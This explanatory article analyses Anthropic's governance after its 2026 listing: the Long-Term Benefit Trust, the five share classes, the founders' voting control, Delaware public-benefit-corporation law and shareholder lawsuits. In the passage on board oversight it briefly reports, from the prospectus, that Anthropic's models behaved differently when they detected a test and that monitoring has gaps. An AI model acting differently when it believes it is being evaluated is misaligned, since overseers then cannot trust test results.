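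Anthropic and its lawyers had defended the override before the blog criticised it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the Trust had to be hard to undo when the stakes were high, but that a new structure is rarely right on the first try. It called the Trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend the design to others. Morley and colleagues, who were not neutral because they had helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, described the override as protection for shareholders against the trustees. They also pointed out that the required majority would grow over time. These are good reasons for having an override, but they do not explain why its terms had to be secret.

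Anthropic later responded to a smaller complaint by listing its directors and trustees on a permanent web page. An Anthropic employee argued in an online discussion that management has no formal control over the Trust's appointments, even if the trustees listen to its advice. The public evidence supports this. By 2026 the Trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors, and the charter offered no easy way to remove that right.

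The stronger doubt is whether the Trust would use its power. OpenAI's board had clear legal authority when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but it reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees could face similar pressure. They also have other jobs, depend on the company for much of their information and consult its chief executive about new trustees. Some critics have therefore proposed full-time trustees and independent staff, which would help more than another change to the voting thresholds.

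### What had the Trust done by October 2026?

The Trust's clearest achievement was electing four directors: Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. All four came from senior positions in business, and none was known for work on AI safety. The trustees had also appointed four new members of the Trust since 2023.

The Trust also has an advisory role. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have in place as its models become more dangerous. The board must consult the Trust before approving any change to the policy, and no change can be made without the board's approval, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. By late 2025 the Trust was also receiving reports on the capabilities and safeguards of new models before their release. This gave the trustees a chance to object early, but it did not give them a veto.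 If Anthropic ignored their advice, their remedy was to replace the directors they had elected.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times, and some critics saw the third version as a retreat from earlier promises. There is no public record of what the trustees advised. The Trust is not known to have removed a director, delayed a model or publicly disagreed with Anthropic's management.

This record fits equally well with a Trust that settles its concerns in private and one that rarely raises any. Shareholders are not known to have tried to override the Trust either, so neither its powers nor the limits on them had been tested publicly by the time of the listing.

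## Who controls Anthropic after the listing?

Anthropic's seven co-founders and the Trust share control of the company. The Trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders, through a company called the Founder LLC, have enough votes to fill the other three seats and to decide almost everything else that shareholders vote on. They can also overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees join them, so the employees could settle a serious dispute between the founders and the trustees. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, and they have no vote on the directors the Trust elects.

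### The five classes of shares

When Anthropic listed, it adopted five classes of common stock. Class A and Class N shares carry a claim on the company's profits, while Class E, F and T shares carry only votes.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
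| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | The Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The general vote covers the matters that Anthropic puts to all its shareholders, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Popular AI (2026) warns in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* against adding the founders' 50.1% to the Trust's board majority, because the two apply to different votes.

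**Class A** is the only class the public could buy in the IPO. According to the S-1, buyers generally can't change the result of a shareholder vote or a director election "regardless of how they vote". Class A shares do not convert into any other class. The founders also own Class A shares, about 240 million each according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

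**Class N** shares, which have no ordinary vote, belong mostly to companies that do business with Anthropic. By Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the sale, before counting the over-allotment shares, and Google owned 13.4%. A fund that Anthropic set up for public benefit holds about another 5%, so roughly a third of the company's stock is Class N.

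A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells or transfers it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake on the stock exchange, the buyers would get votes. Those votes would come out of the 49.9% that Class A holders already share, so the sale would reduce other public shareholders' influence but not the founders'.

Anthropic's suppliers have some leverage even without votes. Their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which delivery milestones release payments and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

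Classes E, F and T exist only to assign power. The Trust's share does not expire, but the founders' share ends once too few of them remain in the Founder LLC.

The Anthropic S-1 also describes the company as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from some requirements, including having a majority of independent directors. The exemption makes little practical difference as long as the Trust fills most of the board seats with people from outside the company.

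### How the Founder LLC votes

The Founder LLC's members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. A majority of them decides how the Class F share votes. As Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven can therefore control the general vote. The Amodei siblings would need two of the others to vote with them.

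The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. It always has 50.1% of the total, so its votes increase whenever Anthropic issues more Class A shares:

Class F votes = number of Class A shares × 50.1 ÷ 49.9

That is about 1.004 votes for every Class A share. If there were 10 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would have 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then issued another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would have 12.05 billion votes, still 50.1% of the total. Founders with 10.04 billion ordinary votes would have dropped to 45.6% after the same sale.

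Lichtenberg reports that each founder can keep a say over the Class F share even after giving away 98% of their shares.

If a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders vote 60% to 40% in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes split the same way and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. When the founders are deadlocked, the Class A holders, who include the founders, therefore decide the outcome.

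Ties will be rare while there are seven members, because when all seven take part in a yes-or-no vote, one side must have at least four votes. A tie can happen if a member abstains or leaves.

| Members of the Founder LLC | Votes needed for a majority | Can a yes-or-no vote be tied? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | Yes, 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | Yes, 2–2 |
| 3 | 2 | No |

(The table assumes that every member votes.)

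The Class F share expires once the LLC has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, control can become concentrated. If four founders left, any two of the remaining three could decide the general vote.

Someone new may also be able to inherit a founder's influence. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reported that the filing lets the founders name successors, confidentially and in order of preference. Shareholders therefore don't know who might later help direct the Class F share.

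### Why is Ben Mann not in the Founder LLC?

Ben Mann has been at Anthropic since it began in January 2021, and co-leads its experimental arm, Anthropic Labs. The company called him a co-founder when it announced a new Singapore office on 14 October 2026. The S-1, published twelve days later, does not include him in the Founder LLC. According to a footnote, he is "often referred to as a co-founder" but will take no part in deciding how to vote the Class F share.

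The San Francisco Standard first reported the omission. An Anthropic spokesperson told the paper that Mann's role had not changed and that it was still fair to call him a co-founder.

The omission doesn't seem to result from a recent dispute. Dario Amodei said at a 2024 event that Anthropic had seven co-founders, and a company video that December featured seven. Anthropic seems to have distinguished between Mann and the others for years while sometimes using the same title for all of them.

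The footnote adds that the prospectus's other references to co-founders do not include Mann, so he presumably counts as an ordinary employee and can receive Class E shares. With Mann, the LLC would have eight members, so a majority would be five and a 4–4 tie would be possible.

### What can the Trust do?

The Trust can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has had the right to four seats since February 2026, according to Zinner, so the listing did not increase its share of the board. The general vote now fills all three other seats, one of which belonged to investors with preferred shares before the listing.

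Zinner found that the Trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four board seats. The other three are not a majority of the seven-seat board, so the Trust's control could depend on that approval in a dispute.

The Trust can also advise the company, but according to the S-1 it has no authority over daily management or strategy. Its trustees can't order Anthropic to delay a model, cut its spending or change what Claude is allowed to do, but they can choose directors who would. The directors oversee the company's executives and, as in other Delaware corporations, can dismiss the chief executive.

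Popular AI describes control of Anthropic as a chain that runs from the Trust to the board, then to the executives and finally to the staff who build and run Claude. Because the chain is long, the Trust is poorly suited to correcting a single decision. If the trustees thought that a model Anthropic was about to release was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. New directors would then have to learn enough to overrule the company's experts.

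The trustees still choose new trustees themselves, and they can renew their one-year terms without limit. They have to tell the board's Nominating and Governance Committee about new appointments in advance, which gives the directors a chance to object. Each appointment needs a majority of the trustees. Only four were serving when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, so a 2–2 split would have blocked an appointment.

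### How can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The employees take part through their Class E shares, which Anthropic issues to staff but not to the co-founders. According to the cover of the S-1, these shares are "entitled to vote only on certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections.

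The cover gives no voting thresholds and refers readers to the filing's chapters on governance and capital stock. The thresholds matter because a rule requiring half of the employees' votes would let the founders win with fairly broad support, while one requiring three-quarters would let a determined minority of staff protect the Trust.

The arrangement gives employees a role that investors had under the charter in force until September 2026. Investors have an obvious reason to remove trustees who reduce profits. Employees' motives are more mixed, because many own stock but also have to live with the company's safety decisions, and some joined because of its mission.

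Employees may not be an independent check. They work for the founders, who can promote or dismiss them. Management also decides whom to hire, which influences who will hold Class E shares in a few years. In a dispute, employees might well side with Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's staff did with Sam Altman in 2023, especially if the trustees could not explain their reasons in public.

But the employees' consent still matters. If the founders wanted to remove the Trust to release a dangerous model, the voters would include the employees who had tested it. The founders would have to make their case to people who knew more about the model than any outside investor.

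### Four possible disputes

**A proposal from the founders passes even if every public shareholder opposes it.** The Class F share provides 50.1% of the general vote, and the founders can add the votes from their own Class A shares. The public would win only if the founders failed to reach a majority among themselves, because the Class F votes would then follow the Class A votes.

The founders would still need the board's approval for some decisions. Under Delaware law, the board must approve most mergers and changes to the company's charter before shareholders vote on them. If the founders proposed to sell Anthropic to a larger company, the Trust's directors could refuse, even though public shareholders could not stop the sale.

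**The Trust could replace its directors against the founders' wishes.** The trustees could remove the directors they had elected and choose others who agreed with them. The founders couldn't use the Class F share to stop this, because it has no vote on the Trust's seats. The new directors could then dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive by four votes to three.

If the Trust could not fill the seat that needs additional approval, the board would be split evenly between the Trust's three directors and three elected by the founders. The board might then be unable to act, which would leave the existing managers in charge.

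Even if the Trust won the vote, Amodei would remain a director, since the general vote elects him. The founders would still control every other shareholder vote. A new chief executive would have to run a company in which the previous one sat on the board and, with three of his co-founders, held a majority of the general vote.

**If the founders and employees move against the Trust** and both groups reach the required majorities, they can overrule it, and the trustees could not change the outcome by appealing to other shareholders. Without enough employees on their side, the founders would have only their three seats and the general vote.

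The outcome of this dispute could depend on who acts first. The Trust can act as soon as its trustees agree, while the founders would have to organise a vote among thousands of staff. Meanwhile, the trustees could replace directors. If overruling the Trust required a change to the charter, the new directors might be able to block it, because Delaware law normally requires the board to propose such a change. However, a rule already written into the charter or the trust agreement could let the founders and employees act without the board.

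If five founders left the Founder LLC and no one replaced them, only two members would remain, and the Class F share would expire after 90 days. Class A holders would then have the whole general vote and could elect three directors. The Trust would keep its four seats because the Class T share has no expiry date.

The Trust would have the most power at this point. Someone who bought a majority of the Class A shares would still get only three of the seven board seats. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, although it would do so by choosing directors, not by managing the company.

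If the confidential successors count as founders toward the minimum, the LLC could keep its votes long after most of the original seven have gone. The minimum also applies to membership of the LLC, not employment at Anthropic, so a founder could leave the company and still count while remaining a member.

### The founders' pledge and the Public Benefit Fund

Each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Each holds about 240 million shares, so the pledges cover roughly 1.34 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price and $163 billion at the close on 3 December 2026. Each founder would keep about 48 million shares, worth $5.8 billion at that closing price.

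Keeping the pledge would have no effect on the founders' control.

| Class A shares each founder keeps | Founders' combined stake in Anthropic | Class F share's part of the general vote |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.3% | 50.1% |
| 20%, as pledged | 1.9% | 50.1% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 50.1% |

(The stakes use the fully diluted count of 18.1 billion shares.)

Founders who keep control after promising away most of their wealth have less to gain personally from putting profit ahead of safety, but they would also lose less if they ran the company badly. Critics of founder control usually worry about bad management, because a founder with a small stake can make expensive mistakes mostly with other people's money. Anthropic's founders would still have plenty to lose, since each would keep almost $6 billion after the gifts.

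The pledge would also create new voters, since charities that received Class A shares, or investors who bought those shares from them, would share in the 49.9%.

Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares into its charitable Public Benefit Fund. The stake was worth $70 billion at the offer price and about $102 billion on 3 December. Because the fund's value will depend on Anthropic's success, it may not be the best source of money for work that criticizes the company or would slow it down.

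The fund has little bearing on who controls Anthropic, because its shares do not vote. Lichtenberg calls it Anthropic's own fund, which suggests that the company has the final say over its gifts, but a reporter's wording is weak evidence. If Anthropic directs the fund, the founders and the Trust's directors share another large decision. Shares that the fund gives or sells to unaffiliated holders would generally become Class A shares and gain votes.

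### How unusual is this structure?

Shares with extra votes for founders are now common. According to figures Lichtenberg cites from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. So did 41% of all companies that went public that year, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

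Anthropic's structure differs from the best-known examples in how the founders get their votes and how much of the board they can elect.

**Meta.** Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with ten votes each. In 2025 he owned roughly 14% of the company and had about 61% of the votes, enough to elect the whole board alone. He would eventually lose control if he gave away most of his shares. Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all their stock without losing control, but they need a majority of the group and can elect only three directors.

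Elon Musk has most of the power at SpaceX. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, contrasted this with Anthropic's plan to spread power among a group of executives. The difference is real, but it may be smaller in practice than on paper because Anthropic's founders have worked together for years, two of them are siblings, and several report to the chief executive whose conduct they might have to judge.

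**Palantir**, a data-analysis company, is the closest model for the Class F share. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve a similar arrangement. Palantir's three founders also have Class F stock, whose number of votes varies to keep them at just under half of the total vote as long as they together own a minimum number of shares. Anthropic's founders have slightly over half, so they don't need any other shareholder's support.

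The Ochs-Sulzberger family controls The New York Times Company through a trust that owns nearly all of its Class B shares. Class B shareholders elect about 70% of the directors, and public shareholders elect the rest. The trust's main purpose is to protect the newspaper's independence, so it resembles the Long-Term Benefit Trust more than anything at Meta or SpaceX does.

The family owns valuable stock, chooses the trustees and has run the newspaper for generations, so its trust and its publisher are unlikely to oppose each other. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, have no stake in the company and are not part of its management. This makes them more independent, but they have no wealth or family reputation tied to the company, and a group that includes most of the company's senior leaders can overrule them with the staff's help.

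Anthropic combines founder control like Palantir's with a board majority that the founders do not choose. No large listed company seems to have tried this before, so there is no record of how it works in a crisis.

### Protection of the mission or entrenchment of the founders?

Anthropic presents the structure as protection for its mission, and says in its filing that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Public shareholders might demand faster growth or fewer safety tests, and a company that could lose a vote to them might comply before they even asked. The Class F share removes the threat of such a vote. It also makes a hostile takeover practically impossible while the founders stay, so a buyer less interested in safety could not buy control.

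Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". Investors bought the shares knowing this, and Anthropic's private shareholders presumably approved the structure before the listing, so no one took away their votes without warning.

This argument works only if the founders remain committed to the mission. The Class F share protects whatever a majority of them wants, and would protect them just as well if they became careless or started to care more about winning. Wise objects that the public has to take the founders' suitability on faith. Most of the structure's protection against the founders therefore has to come from the Trust.

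Critics say the Class F share keeps leaders in power whether or not they do well. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that many index funds and governance advocates have opposed such arrangements at other companies. Index funds have particular reason to object because they can't sell a badly run company's shares while it remains in the index.

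Reuters cited Meta as a warning. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders' attempts to raise the subject at its annual meetings. The example complicates Anthropic's argument, because the outside shareholders wanted more caution and the founder's votes let the company ignore them. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that weakening shareholders is not always good for safety.

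Ritter found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that giving founders extra votes helps, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them, and those companies might have done just as well without them. The figures also measure only returns to shareholders, which are just part of what a public benefit corporation is supposed to consider.

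The founders can't choose most of Anthropic's directors, and a majority of the board can replace the chief executive, a risk that a founder like Zuckerberg doesn't face. The Next Web was therefore only partly right when, before the terms were public, it expected the founders to make the final decisions on strategy and leadership.

Mowshowitz instead thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay, and the Trust will matter mainly after they leave. This is probably right for ordinary times. The founders run the company day to day, the trustees can't set its strategy, and the Trust has never been known to oppose management.

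This account is less convincing as a description of a crisis, because it assumes that employees would side with the founders. If the staff were divided, the Trust could remove a chief executive and the founders might be unable to reverse the decision. Even the possibility gives the founders a reason to listen to the trustees now. The Trust's current influence therefore depends on whether the founders expect the trustees to use their votes, and on which side the founders expect employees to take.

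## What can public shareholders make Anthropic do?

Public shareholders can insist on accurate information from Anthropic and seek compensation if it misleads them. They have almost no legal way to make it release a model, hold one back or accept a takeover. Anyone with $2 million of stock can sue the directors for poorly balancing profit and the public good, but the suit would probably fail because Delaware law gives directors strong protection. No shareholder is known to have sued Anthropic in the first two weeks after it listed.

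### What the law requires of Anthropic's directors

Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, created the PBC in 2013. The rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, under the heading *Public Benefit Corporations*, and are short. Ordinary company law covers everything else.

Section 365 requires the board to balance the interests of shareholders, the people affected by the company's conduct and the stated public benefit. It doesn't rank or weight the three, so a board could be within the law whether it delayed a risky model or released it.

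Directors of ordinary companies have less discretion. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, quotes a July 2026 ruling that they must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization" (Gadinis 2026).

Section 365 also protects PBC directors when they make balancing decisions. They have met their duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a test that rules out only decisions close to irrational. Owning shares is not in itself a conflict, which matters because Anthropic's founders own so much stock.

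The public has no right to sue under this law. Directors owe no duty to people just because they would gain from the public benefit or suffer from the company's conduct. For example, someone harmed by Claude might sue Anthropic for negligence, but could not sue its directors for striking the wrong balance.

Shareholders are entitled to a report at least every two years on how the company has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must give the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. The law does not require the company to publish the report or have it audited by an outside party, although a charter can require both.

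Anthropic's board therefore has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as success. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says that people inside the Silicon Valley "bubble" might not ask the right questions about public benefit. A shareholder could presumably get a court to order a missing report, but not to require tougher standards in it.

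The eight sections don't require a special vote to give up PBC status. Unless its charter requires more, Anthropic could do it like any other charter change, with the approval of the board and a majority of the general vote. Public shareholders could neither force nor block the change, but the Trust's directors could block it on the board.

### Who can bring a balancing suit?

Section 367 sets a minimum shareholding for anyone who sues to enforce the balancing duty. At an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. At a listed company, they must own at least 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. For any listed company worth more than $100 million, the lesser amount is $2 million.

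At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic was about $30 billion of stock. Dividing $2 million by $83 gives 24,097 shares.

| Date (2026) | Valuation | 2% of the company | Shares worth $2 million | Minimum needed to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, before the listing | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | Not available | $19.3 billion |
| 18 November, at $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | 24,097 | $2 million |
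| 3 December, at $121.04 | $2.2 trillion | $44 billion | 16,524 | $2 million |

(The 2% figures use the fully diluted valuation. The law counts only shares that already exist, so the true figures are somewhat lower.)

Listing on Nasdaq therefore cut the minimum to about a ten-thousandth of what it had been in May. A hundred people with $20,000 of stock each could now meet it together, and so could a charity that wanted to hold Anthropic to its mission. Only the founders and a few very large investors could have met the earlier minimum.

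Delaware has also closed a possible way around the minimum. The older text, in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), applied the minimum only to derivative suits, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. The minimum now applies to every action to enforce the balancing duty, including one a shareholder brings in their own name.

Suits about other matters, such as directors enriching themselves at the company's expense, do not have to meet this test.

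### What have the courts decided?

The law firm Weil counted nearly two dozen Delaware public benefit corporations that were listed or about to list, but found there were still few rulings on their directors' duties. The best known of these companies, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic.

The main ruling is *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which Delaware's Court of Chancery issued on 29 July 2026. It concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students and was short of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders offered $20 million in return for converting their existing loans into shares, which would raise their stake from around 25% to nearly 85%, according to *Delaware Chancery* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net.

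Other shareholders sued. They accepted that the committee of directors who reviewed the deal was independent, but argued that it had failed in its duties with the lenders' help. The court dismissed the case without a trial and barred the plaintiffs from filing it again. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts to overcome the protection in section 365.

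The MPower ruling is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants to sue Anthropic. MPower's shareholders objected to a deal that handed over control of their company, and Delaware courts normally scrutinize directors most closely in such deals. A decision about when to release a model is much more like everyday business. But the MPower decision is a single ruling by a trial court, and Delaware's Supreme Court could take a different view.

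Shareholders are more likely to win in court when they can show that directors were serving someone else's interests. In October 2026 the same court stopped the internet company Cloudflare from changing its share structure to keep its two founders in control. According to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*, the shareholders had a reasonable chance of proving that a committee of directors had acted to appease the founders. Anthropic's public shareholders would find it hard to bring a similar suit, because the founders' extra votes were in place before the public bought any shares. They could more easily challenge a later deal that gave the founders more votes.

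### Two hypothetical suits

Suppose Anthropic's board delays a new model by six months for more safety tests, and the delay costs $10 billion in revenue. A fund with 30,000 shares sues, arguing that the directors gave up profit without good reason.

The fund meets the $2 million test at the offer price. It must also have owned shares when the board made the decision, a condition for derivative suits in Delaware. This suit would be derivative because the company lost the money, so any compensation would go to Anthropic, not the fund.

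The fund would then have to ask the board to bring the case itself, or show that at least half the directors (four on a board of seven) could not judge the request fairly. That would be hard to show, because the directors the Trust elects have no obvious personal interest in a delay.

If the case got further, the directors would rely on section 365. They would show that they had read the test results and revenue forecasts, and many sensible people would approve of testing a powerful AI model for longer. Anthropic also warned investors that it makes decisions like this. Gadinis points out that the founders' letter in the prospectus describes holding back the company's most capable model, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors".

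The fund would almost certainly lose. Its chances would improve if a director who voted for the delay had a large stake in a rival, or if the board had decided without looking at any evidence. Even then, the directors might not have to pay. Most large Delaware companies excuse their directors from damages for carelessness. Under section 365, directors who balance interests badly but have no conflict of interest are not treated as disloyal or acting in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise.

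If the board released a model despite warnings from Anthropic's own testers, and criminals used it to shut down hospitals, the patients and hospitals could not sue over the balancing duty, but a charity with $2 million of stock could. The founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, which should create several charities with far more stock than that.

The directors would have the same protection as in the delay suit. They might argue that holding the model back would have left the market to a less careful competitor. A judge who disagreed would still have to accept the decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a person of sound judgment could have made. It is also unclear what the charity could win. If the release was profitable, Anthropic would have no loss to recover, and an order to withdraw the model would come too late to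 prevent the attack.

A claim that directors failed to oversee the company looks more promising. Directors of any Delaware company can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor its most important risks, or if they knowingly ignore warnings. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors later settled a similar suit over the 737 MAX aircraft for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. These suits enforce a different duty from the one in section 365, so the $2 million test probably does not apply.

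Anthropic has a defence that Blue Bell did not. A board committee on safety and risk helps to oversee its models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). But Gadinis thinks monitoring is the company's weak point. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and it may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. If directors heard repeatedly about a specific gap and did nothing, shareholders could have a case, but they would have to prove bad faith, which few plaintiffs manage.

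The result could also depend on who approved the release. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Trust must both approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk that other companies' AI already poses. Skipping that approval would make it much harder for the directors to show that they were informed. Section 365 protects only directors' decisions, so an executive who acted alone would have to rely on the more general protection courts give business decisions.

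Shareholders can look for evidence before they sue. Delaware law lets any shareholder with a proper purpose inspect certain records, including board minutes and the papers that directors received. There is no minimum shareholding, but a shareholder who suspects wrongdoing must show some basis for the suspicion. This may be the most useful right Delaware law gives a small investor worried about safety.

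### Can shareholders enforce the Trust's rules?

Few investors will ever be able to enforce the rules in the trust agreement, which Anthropic published for the first time as an exhibit to the S-1. Critics had been asking to see those rules since 2023.

Sharma found that outside shareholders can sue under the agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes, have held them for at least a year, and keep them until the case is over. The 10% calculation leaves out the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own. Anthropic, the Founder LLC and the trustees can each enforce the agreement without meeting these conditions.

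Anthropic probably has between 9 billion and 13 billion Class A shares, so 10% would be around a billion, close to the 1.127 billion it sold in its IPO. Investors who first bought in the IPO cannot qualify before November 2027, however many shares they hold. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares carry no ordinary votes, so they don't count toward the 10%. In practice, only a group of large early investors could bring such a suit.

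If the trustees neglected their duties with the founders' approval, public shareholders would therefore have to hope that someone else objected.

### Votes, proposals and Nasdaq's rules

Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders in director elections, but they can put proposals to the annual meeting, such as a request for a report on safety testing. Under the SEC's 2020 rules, a shareholder submitting a proposal must have held at least $25,000 of stock for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. A buyer in the IPO could therefore submit a proposal in November 2027 at the earliest, although the SEC has been planning to revise these rules.

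Most such proposals are only advisory, so a board can ignore one that passes. If the founders opposed a proposal with both their Class F votes and their own Class A shares, it could get only a little over 40% of the vote, even if everyone else supported it. A vote of 35% in favour would then mean that most outside shareholders disagreed with the founders, which might embarrass the board but would not force it to act.

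Nasdaq's governance rules add some protection. They normally require that a majority of directors be independent, and that independent directors set executives' pay and choose board candidates. As a controlled company, Anthropic can claim exemptions from all these requirements. It must still have an audit committee of only independent directors, although newly listed companies get up to a year to meet this rule. Nasdaq also forbids companies to weaken existing public shareholders' voting rights, for example by issuing new shares with extra votes.

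The exemption on choosing candidates could affect the balance of power on the board. For its fourth seat, the Trust needs additional approval from the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to Ortutay. Without the exemption, independent directors would normally choose the candidates.

Shareholders can complain to Nasdaq if Anthropic breaks the exchange's listing rules, but courts have mostly refused to let shareholders sue over such rules. Nasdaq's strongest penalty is to delist the company, which would hurt the shareholders too.

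### Suits over misleading statements

Federal securities law gives public shareholders their strongest rights. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the registered shares can sue if the registration statement contained an important false statement or left out something needed to make it accurate. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

Section 11 limits what they can recover by measuring losses from the offer price, even for someone who paid more on the exchange. An investor who bought at $111.50 in the first trade and sold at $81.91 on 24 November lost $29.59 a share, but could claim at most $1.09. Anyone who still held their shares on 3 December, when the price closed at $121.04, had no loss to claim.

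Plaintiffs under section 11 must also trace their shares to the registration statement they say was misleading, as the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 in a case against the software company Slack. This is easy for someone who got shares from the underwriters but harder for someone who bought on Nasdaq, because Anthropic's staff could sell some of their own shares from the first day and electronic trading mixes all the shares together. The companies in the private placement cannot use section 11, because Anthropic did not register their shares.

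Rule 10b-5, a broader anti-fraud rule, covers anything a company tells the market, including safety reports, blog posts and interviews. Plaintiffs must prove that the company lied or was reckless, and that the share price fell because the truth came out.

Either kind of suit could concern safety. Courts usually treat a general claim such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead an investor, so specific claims carry more risk. For example, the S-1 describes a team that analyses every model before release for capabilities that could help cyberattackers. If Anthropic were already skipping this analysis when it sold the shares, the description would be false. If it stopped a year later, the S-1 would still have been accurate, but repeating the claim would be a new false statement.

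The S-1 has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. They make these suits harder to win, because an investor can't easily claim that Anthropic hid the gaps in its monitoring when the prospectus describes them. But a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company on this basis in 2021, over a security flaw in its Google+ social network.

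A company that loses such a case pays money to investors. It does not have to withdraw a model or hire more safety researchers, and the people the model harmed get nothing. The main effect on safety is indirect. Executives who may have to defend a statement in court have a reason to check that it is true. Gadinis told Ortutay that this pressure to be open could matter as much as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure. But a company that fears lawsuits may instead publish less about its safety problems.

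### Could Anthropic keep these disputes out of court?

SpaceX has tried to limit shareholder lawsuits. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* describes an untested system that sends shareholders' disputes to a Texas business court or private arbitration, and bars class actions, in which many investors sue together. Lawyers expect investors to challenge the system.

Anthropic has less freedom because it is a Delaware company. Delaware does not let a company's charter or bylaws bar shareholders from bringing claims about its internal affairs in the state's courts. Since 2025, a company that restricts where shareholders can bring other claims must also leave at least one Delaware court open to those claims. Mandatory arbitration like SpaceX's would probably break these rules.

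Listed Delaware companies usually require shareholders to bring internal disputes in the Court of Chancery, which has no juries, and claims under the 1933 Act in federal court. Anthropic probably does the same. These requirements limit where shareholders can sue but don't take away their right to sue.

Anthropic could get around Delaware's rules by reincorporating in another state. The board would have to propose the move and the founders could then approve it, so the directors the Trust elects are again the main protection.

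### Can shareholders force a sale?

Dissatisfied shareholders at most companies can sell to a buyer who then replaces the board, but that would not work at Anthropic while the Class F share exists. Anthropic has also capped the stake of Amazon, one of its largest investors, at 12%, according to Rijo's reading of the S-1's exhibits. The cap must be measured differently from Zinner's figure of 14.6%, perhaps by including shares promised but not yet issued.

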